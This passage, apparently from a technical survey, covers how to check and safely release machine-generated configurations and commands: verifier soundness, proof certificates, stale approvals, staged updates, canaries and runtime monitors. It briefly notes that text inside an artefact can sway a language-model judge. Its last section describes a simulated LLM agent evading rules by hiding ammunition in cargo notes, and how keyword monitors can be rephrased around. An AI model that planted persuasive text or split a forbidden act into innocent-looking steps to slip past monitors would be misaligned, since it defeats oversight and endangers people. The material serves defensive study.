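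*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) presents Agni, a tool that looks for errors of this kind. It turns the verifier's code for tracking values into logical formulas and checks whether the calculated range always contains the true value. Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs across 16 kernel versions, all since fixed. Ordinary tests might have missed many of them. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026), about a similar verifier, describes hundreds of instructions with tens of special cases each.

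Network verifiers are harder to check this way because they model the behaviour of manufacturers' routers. Metha, which Birkner and colleagues presented in 2021, tests them against real router software. It generates valid configurations with unusual combinations of settings, loads each one into both the verifier and the router software, and compares the resulting routes. If the routes differ, Metha removes settings one at a time until it finds the smallest configuration that still causes the difference. It found bugs in all three tools its developers tested. A reviewer can do something similar on a small scale by comparing the verifier's predictions with the behaviour of a test router that has the settings used in the change.

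When no reference system exists, researchers can compare verifiers with one another. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run through the network themselves.

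This check used to allow a small numerical tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network's output must stay below 5 for inputs from 0 to 1. One tool proves this, and another submits the input 1.00005 as a counterexample, with an output of 5.2. The proof is right, but with enough tolerance the counterexample would also count. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the specification's input constraints exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer cannot be used to penalise another tool's proof.

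Ladner and colleagues counted these incorrect results or missing counterexamples on the main set of 3,373 problems:

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect or missing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column includes errors other than false proofs, and part of Agate's total came from a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. It omits any false proof for which no tool found a counterexample. Two of the benchmarks address this omission. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as neural networks, and the other contains counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. The organisers are considering using known answers to score future competitions.

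A tool can have a good record without being sound, as SobolBox does. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and searching for extreme values, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound because the true range may be wider. The organisers credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two incorrect results of any kind.

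Vibecheck came second overall, and its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. As with a generated controller, a reviewer needs to know whether another program can check its answers.

### Certificates and witnesses

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the artefact on it. To make a "safe" verdict checkable too, a verifier can produce a *proof certificate*, which lists every step of its reasoning. Let p mean that the firewall permits a packet, and g that the packet is going from a guest to a management host. For the corrected firewall list, a certificate could be:

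1. ¬p ∨ ¬g (from the firewall rules)
2. p (the solver looks for a permitted packet)
3. g (the packet must also be forbidden)
4. ¬g (from lines 1 and 2)
5. contradiction (from lines 3 and 4)

Lines 4 and 5 use the same rule. If one line contains a statement and another contains its negation, the two cancel and the rest of both lines forms a new line. A solver needs complex methods to find such a proof, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rule. If a bug in the solver produces an invalid step, the checker rejects the certificate. The reviewer therefore needs to trust only the small checker and the translation of the firewall rules into line 1. If that translation omits a "permit" rule, the certificate can be valid even though the firewall is unsafe.

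The method also works for proofs too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Claude proving security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. A reviewer can leave those lines to a proof checker and concentrate on what the theorems state. Neural network verifiers are less advanced in this respect, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory certificates as a long-term goal for their competition.

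A *verification witness* contains less detail than a certificate but helps another tool, called a *validator*, repeat the verification. For the program with two counters described earlier, the witness could supply the invariant that both counts are always equal, so the validator would only have to check the invariant, not find it. When a program is unsafe, the witness describes a run that leads to the violation.

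Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* gives results for verifiers and validators on thousands of programs. A verifier earns two points for a correct proof and loses 32 for a false one. Where the rules require a witness, the verifier scores only if at least one validator confirms the witness. Validators get five minutes of processor time to check a proof's witness, and verifiers get 15 minutes to solve the original problem.

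An answer can be correct even if no validator confirms it. The k-induction version of ESBMC, the model checker behind ESBMC-PLC, gave no wrong answers in the largest category of C programs, but no validator confirmed its witnesses for 2,456 of its 9,729 correct answers. The witnesses may have been too vague, or the validators too limited. A reviewer who requires confirmation should treat an unconfirmed answer as "unknown".

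Validators make mistakes too. UAutomizer, the best overall at checking witnesses for proofs, correctly judged 74,061 of them and wrongly confirmed 11. These counts are approximate because the organisers decided many of the expected answers by a vote among validators, so a mistake shared by most validators would count as correct. UAutomizer also competes as a verifier, and a fault in code that the two versions share might affect both a proof and its confirmation. It is therefore safer to use a verifier and a validator from different developers.

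Some programs have no supported witness format. In 2026, the competition did not support proof witnesses for its categories of programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. This could affect industrial controllers, which often store temperatures and pressures as floating-point numbers. The reviewer of such a program might instead ask for a second proof from an unrelated verifier.

### From the rules as written to the rules in force

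A certificate about a configuration file does not cover the software that loads the file. FreeBSD's firewall normally applies the last rule that matches a packet, unlike the first-match firewall in earlier examples. Consider these rules for incoming traffic:

1. block everything;
2. pass everything;
3. block everything.

The third rule should block all incoming packets. But in FreeBSD's *pfctl* (2026), a user reports that the loading program deletes a rule if an identical one appears earlier, even when the rules in between make it necessary. The firewall would then have only the first two rules and let everything in. FreeBSD's *pfctl -vnf and pfctl -vf output differs for identical input* adds that a dry run still shows all three rules. An engineer who verified the file or the dry-run output would have a valid proof about a different set of rules from the one the firewall uses.

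Linux has had a bug in a similar place. Its packet-filtering system, nftables, includes an optimiser that looks for rules it can combine. The optimiser's developers found that one comparison was the wrong way round, so it could treat two different instructions for rejecting a packet as identical. They fixed the original code in March 2025, but Sutter's (2026) patch for Red Hat's version of Linux, *optimize*, is dated July 2026. A fix may therefore exist without having reached a device, so a reviewer needs to know which version the device uses.

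The simplest precaution is to load the configuration on a test device with the same software, export the rules in force, and verify those. This would expose the missing FreeBSD rule. This check still relies on an accurate export, so the engineer should also send a few forbidden packets.

Engineers can also prove that the tools themselves are correct. *Verified Firewall Ruleset Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (Diekmann, 2015) does this for software that analyses Linux firewall rules, using the Isabelle proof assistant. Engineers can also verify the compiled program instead of its source code, so that a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the whole execution of one compiled Linux program. Such a proof still depends on a model of the processor and operating system.

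### Formal checkers and language-model judges

A language model can also act as a judge, reading an artefact and deciding whether to approve it. The most useful measure for a reviewer is how often an accepted artefact turns out to be wrong. Results already mentioned give this figure for three kinds of check:

| Check | What counts as wrong | Share of accepted results |
|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer on C programs | a false proof | 3 of 11,856 (0.03%) |
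| Astrogator on generated Ansible programs | a program that failed the reference tests | 70 of 347 (20%) |
| SemaPLC's own checks, including a model's checklist review | a simulated run that did not complete its task | 172 of 414 (42%) |

These figures cannot be used to rank the tools, because the tasks differed and some had a higher proportion of faulty programs. UAutomizer's developers could also see the benchmark and correct their tool before the final run. But the organisers had given UAutomizer a precise property to check, whereas SemaPLC had to derive its tests from written requirements. Most of Astrogator's errors came from one ambiguous instruction, even though Astrogator is a formal checker.

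Unlike a formal checker, a judge can read the owner's original request, but its decisions are less consistent. In the ReGeNet experiment, the scoring model sometimes applied the same criteria differently to two versions of a configuration. A judge may also be influenced by text in the artefact, such as a comment claiming that the security team has approved an exception.

Judges can miss subtle faults as well. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes using proofs to find such faults in blockchain software. One theorem states that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks in 2025, and the company now expects AI agents could cut this to less than one. As proofs take less work, saving time becomes a weaker reason to use a judge for a property that a formal checker could settle.

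A judge is the only automatic option for questions that no formal checker can decide, such as whether a change is what the customer meant, whether a hazard analysis has overlooked something, or whether an operator is likely to misunderstand a warning. As with ReGeNet's reviewer, it is safer to have the judge raise objections than approve a release alone. A mistaken objection then takes some of the reviewer's time, and the other checks can still catch any fault the judge misses.

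An organisation that wants a judge to approve changes should first test it on faulty artefacts it has not seen. The calculation for simulation runs also applies here. If the judge rejects every artefact in a random sample of 299, the organisation can be 95 per cent confident that the judge approves fewer than 1 per cent of such artefacts. The result may not apply to other kinds of fault or to a later version of the model.

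### Assurance cases and tool qualification

No single method is enough to answer all of the reviewer's questions. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "this drone is safe to fly in the mine", to the evidence for it. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that built one for a drone that inspects underground mines. If the drone loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land safely. The engineers combined a hazard analysis with simulated flights and laboratory experiments.

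Suppose a proof shows that the planned route always stays at least a metre from the walls, provided the map is correct. Laboratory flights show that the drone strays up to 30 centimetres from its route, and surveyors find that the map is accurate to 20 centimetres. Together, these results leave a margin of 50 centimetres. Without the flights and the survey, the proof would not show how close the drone itself could come to the walls. The flight measurements would also need to cover conditions in the mine, such as strong air currents.

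The engineers also carried out a *dependent failure analysis*, which looks for a single cause that could defeat several safeguards. For example, if the drone uses the same camera to follow its route and detect obstacles, dust on the lens could disable both functions. The evidence can have the same weakness. If the proof and the simulator both use a map that omits a low beam, their agreement is not evidence that the drone will avoid the beam.

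Functional-safety standards also cover how far engineers can rely on their tools. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, divides offline tools into three classes. An error in a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot directly affect the program or its verification. A T2 tool, such as a verifier, can miss a fault in the program but cannot introduce one, while a T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce one. Engineers must have documentation for T2 and T3 tools and assess how those tools could fail. For T3 tools, they also need evidence that the tool behaves as documented.

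The aviation standard DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool, which is necessary when the tool replaces or reduces required work and nobody verifies its output. The requirements for a verifier are stricter if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks. A language model that writes controller code would be very hard to qualify, because nobody can specify its output precisely and its provider may update it. Verifying everything the model writes is more practical. The reviewer then needs the qualification evidence for the version of the verifier that the engineers used.

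The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners make similar recommendations for AI in industrial control. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025, they advise operators to test AI systems before relying on them, keep people responsible for safety, and plan for a safe response if the AI fails.

### An acceptance record

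The reviewer's questions can become fields in a form. This is a completed record for an invented change to the guest firewall:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Let guests open the Wi-Fi sign-in page at 10.9.0.50 on port 443 |
| Version | Rule file with fingerprint 7c41e9, written by a language model |
| Constraint | Guests must not reach any other management host or port; the network's owner confirmed this on 2 December |
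| Specifications | Block all other guest traffic to 10.9.0.0/24; permit the sign-in page; leave all other access unchanged |
| Test of specifications | They rejected both faulty rule orders from earlier attempts |
| Model | The firewall's rules for new connections; a separate Batfish report covers paths around the firewall |
| Assumptions | Guests cannot use addresses outside 10.2.0.0/16; an engineer tested this on the guest Wi-Fi on 3 December |
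| Verdict | All three specifications proved, with no skipped or unknown results; verifier version 4.2 |
| Independent check | A separate program accepted all three proof certificates |
| Deployed form | A test firewall with the same software loaded the file, and the exported rules passed the same checks |
| Not covered | Security flaws in the sign-in server |
| Decision | Approved by the duty network engineer; expires if the rules, address plan or firewall software changes |

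The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, which lets the reviewer confirm that nobody has edited the file since the check. If a field is empty, the change should go back to the engineer who submitted it.

The "not covered" field may still be a reason to refuse the change. Guests can now send traffic to a server on the management network, and an attacker who took control of that server might be able to reach other machines on that network without crossing the firewall, even though the proofs would still be correct. The reviewer could reasonably ask the engineer to move the sign-in page to a separate network before approving the change.

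## Releasing a checked command or change before the check goes out of date

A command can become unsafe between its approval and the moment it takes effect. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assembly station whose conveyor has stopped. A planner built on a language model takes about a second to generate a command to restart it, and the command may then wait for someone to confirm it. Meanwhile, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command still looks correct and has passed its check, but if it takes effect now, the conveyor will start while the operator may be reaching into it.

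A *stale release* is the release of a command whose approval was right when given but no longer holds. Computer scientists call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. They first studied it in file systems, where an attacker could swap a file after a program had checked it but before the program wrote to it. In a factory, the problem can arise without an attacker because the plant itself changes after the check.

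### Estimating how long an approval lasts

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how often a check's verdict changes during a delay. They used five simulated systems: a sensor network, a tool for managing cloud resources, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an object-detection service and a job dispatcher. For each proposed action, they ran the same check on the system's current state and on its state a few steps later.

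After a delay of eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3 per cent of cases for the job dispatcher and 48.4 per cent for the sensor network. These figures also count rejected actions that had become acceptable. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight, but in the sensor network it was already close to 48 per cent after one step.

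Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval a limited lifetime, or horizon:

horizon = margin / recent volatility

The margin is the distance between a measurement and its limit. The volatility is a running average of how much the measurement changes per step, with the latest change given a weight of one tenth. Suppose the sensor network may lose at most 0.10 of its packets. It is losing 0.06, and that figure has been changing by about 0.01 per step. The approval then lasts

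(0.10 − 0.06) / 0.01 = 4 steps

If 2 seconds pass between the measurement and the action, and each step takes 0.25 seconds, the command arrives after eight steps. The rule rejects the command and applies a fallback.

Shraga and colleagues tested the rule on actions that were acceptable when checked. Without the rule, 3.4 to 24.7 per cent of these approvals had expired after eight steps, depending on the system. With it, 0 to 1.8 per cent had expired.

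A rule that refused almost everything would also have few expired approvals, so the researchers measured the sensor network's performance. Its average reward was −960 both with the freshness rule and with no rule, but fell to −1,200 with a fixed maximum age for approvals. They did not make this comparison for the other four systems. They also used an exact check as the approver, so the results do not show how the rule would work with a language-model judge, whose approvals may be wrong from the start.

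The rule is a heuristic and does not guarantee that an approval will last K steps. If the measurement could never change by more than b per step, the approval would be certain to last that long whenever K × b was no larger than the margin. But the rule uses an average in place of b, and a sudden change can exceed the average.

For example, suppose the volatility was 0.01 and interference has just raised packet loss from 0.03 to 0.06. The new average is

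0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.012

which gives a horizon of three whole steps. If the loss keeps rising by 0.03 per step, it reaches 0.12 after two steps, and the rule would still release the command.

The rule also needs a measurement that moves towards a limit. It cannot anticipate an operator's pause, because nothing drifts beforehand.

### What a command should declare

D'Agati and colleagues designed the Action Intent Schema, a format in which each command carries the conditions it depends on. For the conveyor, with invented times, it might contain:

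| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Restart the station's conveyor |
| Decision time | 10:15:02 |
| Freshness window | Start checking within 2 seconds of the decision |
| Deadline | Release within 3 seconds of the decision |
| Preconditions | The line is in run mode; the gripper is open |

The runtime system XAIR compares a command's conditions with a stored copy of the plant's state when the command arrives and again just before release. XAIR refuses the command if a value is missing or if it cannot reach the store.

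XAIR can check only the conditions it is given. When D'Agati and colleagues left out the precondition on the line's state, XAIR released the restart after every pause. A language model could easily leave it out too. The plant's operators can therefore set mandatory conditions for each type of action, and the generator cannot remove them. Once the precondition on the line's state was mandatory, XAIR blocked all of these restarts.

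Commands to stop equipment need different treatment, since refusing one could be as dangerous as releasing a stale restart. XAIR releases a stop without checking its preconditions and cancels earlier commands for the same equipment. In tests, XAIR released 238 of 330 restarts after the stop without this cancellation and none with it. Emergency stops bypass XAIR and use separate safety-rated equipment.

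### Why the controller has to make the last check

The PLC that runs the line owns the line's state, and XAIR's store holds only a copy. A pause can therefore escape XAIR's final check, as in this invented sequence:

1. At 0 milliseconds, XAIR reads from its copy that the line is running.
2. At 2 milliseconds, the operator's pause reaches the PLC.
3. At 4 milliseconds, XAIR releases the restart.
4. At 7 milliseconds, news of the pause reaches XAIR's copy.
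5. At 10 milliseconds, the PLC begins a scan and restarts the conveyor.

Checking the copy again at 3 milliseconds would not have helped. Faster hardware can shorten the unprotected interval, but some time always passes between reading a copy and acting on the plant.

D'Agati and colleagues measured this interval by pausing the line shortly after submitting a restart. In one set of 1,100 trials with an emulated controller, 567 restarts took effect on a paused line even though XAIR had checked twice. That proportion depends on when the researchers paused the line, so the length of the interval is more informative. On an emulated local network, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. Over a long-distance connection, it missed at least half of those made 160 to 200 milliseconds after submission.

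The controller processes both the pause and the restart, so it can check the line's state in the same scan that starts the conveyor. No pause can then come between the check and the start. With this kind of *interlock*, none of the 1,100 restarts took effect on a paused line.

An interlock cannot detect a pause that has already ended. Suppose the operator pauses the line, removes a damaged part and puts the line back in run mode. Because the line is running again, the interlock accepts the old restart command, which the planner may have chosen for the removed part. In 1,000 trials in which the line was paused and resumed, the interlock let 285 restarts through after the interruption.

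A *version-conditional command* prevents this. The PLC keeps a counter that goes up by one whenever the line's state changes. If the counter was at 41 when XAIR last read the state, the command is "restart only if the counter is still at 41". The pause raises the counter to 42 and the resumption raises it to 43, so the PLC refuses the command. In the same trials, no version-conditional command took effect after an interruption, and the PLC still carried out every command in the undisturbed control runs.

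This protection covers only state that the controller owns. If the restart also depends on a recipe stored in the factory's management system, the PLC has only a copy of it, so the gap between the check and the restart remains. The counter must never repeat a value while an old command is waiting. D'Agati and colleagues' PLC program reset its counter to zero when it restarted and could run out of numbers after about 327 seconds, which a real installation would have to fix. They used software controllers with no physical equipment attached.

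### False refusals and throughput

A counter that rises for irrelevant changes will block valid commands. If updates arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and Δ seconds pass between the two readings of the counter, the chance of a false refusal is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

With 100 updates a second and a gap of 5 milliseconds, this is 39 per cent.

D'Agati and colleagues compared three kinds of counter in XAIR's store. A single counter for the whole system blocked 12 per cent of valid commands at 20 updates a second and 64 per cent at 100. A counter that covered only the variables a command reads blocked none in that test. But in one recording from a fast sensor, the pressure changed almost constantly without crossing the command's limit, and this counter blocked 37 per cent of valid commands. A counter that rises only when a condition becomes true or false blocked none.

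The last kind takes more computation because the store must re-evaluate conditions whenever a value changes. With 10,000 registered conditions, the store could process at most about 11 updates a second, and XAIR cannot respond to a change until the store has processed it.

The choice of counter matters in the PLC too. In another experiment, the PLC had three other variables that each changed 100 times a second. None of the valid commands took effect when one counter covered everything, but the PLC accepted all 800 when a counter covered only the line's state.

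XAIR can check 148 to 168 commands a second on one core of a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. That is fast enough for occasional commands such as restarts, but continuous control signals need the safety filters described in the next section.

D'Agati and colleagues analysed the event log of a factory workshop to see how often the problem might arise. Conditions changed within a minute of fewer than 1 per cent of decisions, but this rose to 14 per cent when the planner decided at the moment a machine became idle. Within an hour, conditions changed for 5 to 43 per cent of decisions. A final check is therefore most useful for commands that wait in a queue or for a person's approval, and for any command that could injure someone. Even with a final check, the approval itself still needs rechecking after slower changes, such as wear or a new network layout.

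### Changes that pass through unsafe states

Engineers cannot change every device in a network at the same instant. Even if they have verified both the old and new configurations, the network may violate a constraint while some devices run the old configuration and others run the new one.

Suppose router R sends guest traffic to firewall F1, which blocks access to the management hosts, and staff traffic to firewall F2, which permits it. F2 can handle more traffic, so the company wants to swap the two groups. In the new configuration, R sends guests to F2 and staff to F1, F2 blocks access and F1 permits it. Both configurations are correct, but there are six orders in which to change the three devices:

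| First device changed | Immediate effect |
|---|---|
| R | Guests go to F2, which still permits access |
| F1 | Guests still go to F1, which now permits access |
| F2 | Guests stay blocked, but staff lose access |

Only the third option keeps guests out. With this option, the engineer must change R before F1, because guests use F1 until R changes. The engineer must also wait before changing F1, since a guest's packet that left R before the change may still be on its way to F1. Staff have no access until the final step.

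A verifier can look for a safe order in which to update the devices by checking the intermediate configurations. Three devices have 2³ = 8 combinations of old and new settings, but 20 devices have more than a million, so the verifier needs to rule out combinations in groups. Sometimes no order satisfies every constraint. If the company also required uninterrupted staff access, all six possible orders for the three devices would fail.

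A *two-phase update* can satisfy both requirements. R already marks each packet with a tag, say 1, and the firewalls apply their current rules to packets with that tag. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Add the new rules to F1 and F2, but apply them only to packets with tag 2.
2. Switch R to its new rules and have it mark packets with tag 2.
3. Wait until all packets with tag 1 have left the network, then delete the old rules.

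The firewalls apply either only the old rules or only the new ones to each packet, a property called *per-packet consistency*. If a verifier has proved that both configurations keep guests out, no guest packet can get through during the change. The firewalls need enough memory for both sets of rules, and the packets need room for the tag.

Per-packet consistency does not protect constraints that involve many packets. Suppose two links of equal capacity are each 60 per cent full, and an engineer wants to swap their traffic. If one link's traffic moves first, the other link has to carry 120 per cent of its capacity. A long connection may also begin under the old rules and continue under the new ones, which can cause a firewall that tracks connections to mishandle it.

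The method works best when a central system sets the forwarding rules. When routers calculate their own routes, tags do not control the routes that the routers exchange. Engineers can instead direct traffic away from a router, reconfigure the router, check its new routes and then return the traffic. They first need to confirm that the rest of the network can carry the extra load.

### Canaries and rollback

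Engineers often install a change on one or a few devices first, called *canaries*, and watch them before continuing. Canaries can reveal faults that the verifier's model omitted, but a small group will miss many rare ones. If a change makes one device in 100 crash, a group of five canaries has only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a device.

Canaries limit the damage only if a fault stays on the device that has it. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the FAA's early findings pointed to two sites, one of them a radio facility in Arkansas where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised old equipment, and the trouble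 spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres.

The companies and officials involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Years of testing had failed to reveal it, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress that bad installation and configuration were to blame, according to Giaritelli's *FAA reveals how botched router upgrade cascaded into nationwide ground stop* (2026). Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) adds that the fibre-optic line was flawed. None of these accounts mentions a machine-generated configuration.

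For a change like this, engineers need to isolate the canary, for example by limiting how many messages it can send to the rest of the network. They need to watch the other devices as well as the canary.

The timing of the trial also matters. A day before the ground stop, a fault in Microsoft 365 cut many users off from their email. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that a company executive described a cascading failure. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the fault to a hidden Windows defect in the configuration of certain servers. The defect caused failures only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to those servers, and North American use was at its peak, so a canary watched during a quiet night would probably have shown no problem.

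If a canary fails, engineers can *roll back* the change by restoring the previous version. An automatic rollback starts when a measurement crosses a preset limit, such as an error rate twice the normal level. Some routers install a change provisionally and restore the old configuration after a few minutes unless an engineer confirms the new one. The router has to store the old configuration and run the timer itself, because a bad change might cut off its connection to the engineer.

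A rollback is another change and can fail in the same ways. If the engineer restores the three devices in the guest network in the wrong order, guests can reach the management hosts. The previous version's approval may also be out of date. For example, an old rule might let guests reach a sign-in page at 10.9.0.50, an address the company has since given to a password server. Engineers should therefore check the rollback against the current network before they start the original change.

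### Changes that cannot be undone

Restoring an earlier configuration file does not undo the effects of a faulty one. If a faulty program drains a tank of chemicals into a river, reinstalling the old program will not bring them back. A network change can also have irreversible effects. If a firewall admits guests for ten seconds and one of them copies the payroll file, that guest will still have the copy after the rule is restored.

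Engineers can sometimes postpone the irreversible part of a change. They might disable an account for a month before deleting it, or move a robot to its cutting position and check the workpiece before starting the blade. A canary release does not help if a single failure is unacceptable, so the evidence has to come from proofs, simulations and tests on equipment the owner is willing to lose.

Asking a person to confirm an irreversible command makes sense, but it also gives the plant more time to change. If an operator takes three minutes to approve a cut, the system needs to check the workpiece again after the approval. The operator should also see what has changed since the planner proposed the cut.

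### When many changes arrive together

Several American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA blamed the outages on hurried patches for flaws that AI models had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the outages to botched patches. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes patching as a likely major factor but says the causes remained unclear.

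These outages concerned software patches, so they don't show how often generated configurations fail. The published explanations of the FAA and Microsoft outages also don't give hurried security patches as a cause. But the patches do show what can happen when people have to install far more changes than before. According to Stanciuc, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. A cybersecurity executive said in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

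Volume alone increases the risk. Suppose each change has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. The chance of at least one outage is then

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 16 per cent for 170 changes

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75 per cent for 1,400 changes

If people test each change less thoroughly because there are so many, the risk grows further.

Changes that pass the check individually can also conflict with each other. Suppose two firewalls in a row both block guests from the management hosts. One generator proposes deleting the rule from the first firewall because the second has it, and another proposes deleting it from the second because the first has it. A verifier that checks each proposal against the current network will correctly approve both, but once engineers install both, nothing blocks the guests. With 170 changes, there are 14,365 pairs that might conflict, and with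 1,400 there are 979,300.

As with version-conditional commands, each approval can include a fingerprint of the network configuration that the verifier analysed. The installation system refuses the change if the fingerprint no longer matches the current configuration. After the first deletion, the second would need another check, which would fail. The system has to compare the fingerprint and install the change as one operation, so that no other change can happen in between.

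If each change has to wait for a full check of the latest configuration, the queue may grow too long. When a check takes an hour, at most 24 changes can go out in a day, but 1,400 changes a month is about 47 a day. Engineers can check several changes as a batch and split the batch if it fails. They can also limit the fingerprint to the parts of the network the proof depends on, provided the verifier can identify those parts reliably.

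Delaying a security patch has its own risk, because attackers may exploit the flaw in the meantime. The Straits Times reports that of 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363. Engineers could install patches for those flaws first, after a shorter check and with a rollback ready, and give the other patches a full check. They would have to keep updating the list of exploited flaws, since attackers may start exploiting a flaw while its patch is waiting for a full check.

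## Monitoring and enforcing constraints in operation

After release, sensors wear out and learned policies reach states that nobody simulated. A monitor only reports violations, but a safety filter can block or change a command before it takes effect. A false alarm from a monitor wastes an engineer's time, but one from a filter can make a car brake hard on a motorway, so a filter needs stronger evidence that it is reliable.

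### From a formula to a monitor

The hot-water vessel's heater had to switch off within ten seconds of an alarm: G(alarm → F[0,10] heater_off). A monitor for this formula stores a single number, the time of the oldest unanswered alarm. At each reading it does the following:

1. If the stored time is more than ten seconds ago, report a violation.
2. If the heater is off, clear the stored time.
3. If the alarm and the heater are both on and there is no stored time, store the current time.

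Tools can build monitors from formulas automatically, usually by constructing two automata (machines that read events one at a time), one for the formula and one for its negation. After each event, the monitor reports "violated" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the formula, and "satisfied" if no continuation could break it. Otherwise it reports "not yet known". *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains that a monitor may give a final verdict only if no later event could change it.

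The tool works all this out in advance, so the running monitor only looks up its next state in a table. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) reports that the table's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, but a useful monitor can be tiny, as the heater's is.

The rule that guests must sign in before they use the internet, written ¬internet U sign_in, can produce all three verdicts:

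| Events so far | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Guest connects | not yet known |
| Guest connects, then opens a website | violated |
| Guest connects, then signs in | satisfied |

Other formulas allow fewer verdicts. A finite run can show that "Never above 80 °C" has been violated, but not that it has been satisfied, because the water may still overheat later. If the heater rule has no deadline, no finite run can settle it either way, because a waiting alarm may still be answered and a later alarm may never be. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) calls the opening of a run "ugly" if no further events can lead to a final verdict. Engineers should look for such formulas before installing a monitor, because a monitor that can never reach a verdict looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

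Some monitors divide "not yet known" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes. For the heater rule without a deadline, the verdict would be "presumably false" while an alarm is waiting and "presumably true" otherwise. Another option is to write rules that depend on past events, such as "Launch only if someone gave clearance in the past six hours", which is either true or false at the moment of launch.

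### Rules about place, time and text

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, used backward-looking rules to check a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. One rule forbids an aircraft with a protective medical marking to carry ammunition across the front line. An agent can break it in four steps, none of which is forbidden by itself:

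1. It requests the marking.
2. It plans a lawful route across the line.
3. It adds ammunition to the notes on the cargo list, leaving the official cargo field unchanged.
4. It sends the aircraft across.

The framework divides the rule among three monitors. A spatial monitor tracks whether the aircraft has crossed the line, a temporal monitor records that the aircraft still has the marking, and a text monitor processes the notes. Most flights may lawfully cross the line, so the spatial monitor activates the rule without reporting a violation.

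Each check gives one of four verdicts, from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. The combined verdict is the worst that any check gives. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a heuristic, such as a keyword in the notes. It does not mean that later events could change the verdict. An operator can set the framework to refuse presumed violations or refer them to a person.

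The framework applies each proposed action to a copy of the simulated world, checks the result, and carries out the action only if the verdict allows it. Kekatos and colleagues tried nine attacks:

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 78% |
| The best pair | 33% |
| All three, referring presumed violations to a person | 11% |
| All three, refusing presumed violations | 0% |

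A simpler filter that checked each action without a record of earlier ones stopped only a third of the attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate missions. The full framework made no mistakes in 400 randomised scenarios for each of two tasks. However, the scenarios were variations on attacks the researchers designed themselves, and the text monitor only detects fixed words, so an attacker could evade it by rephrasing the notes.

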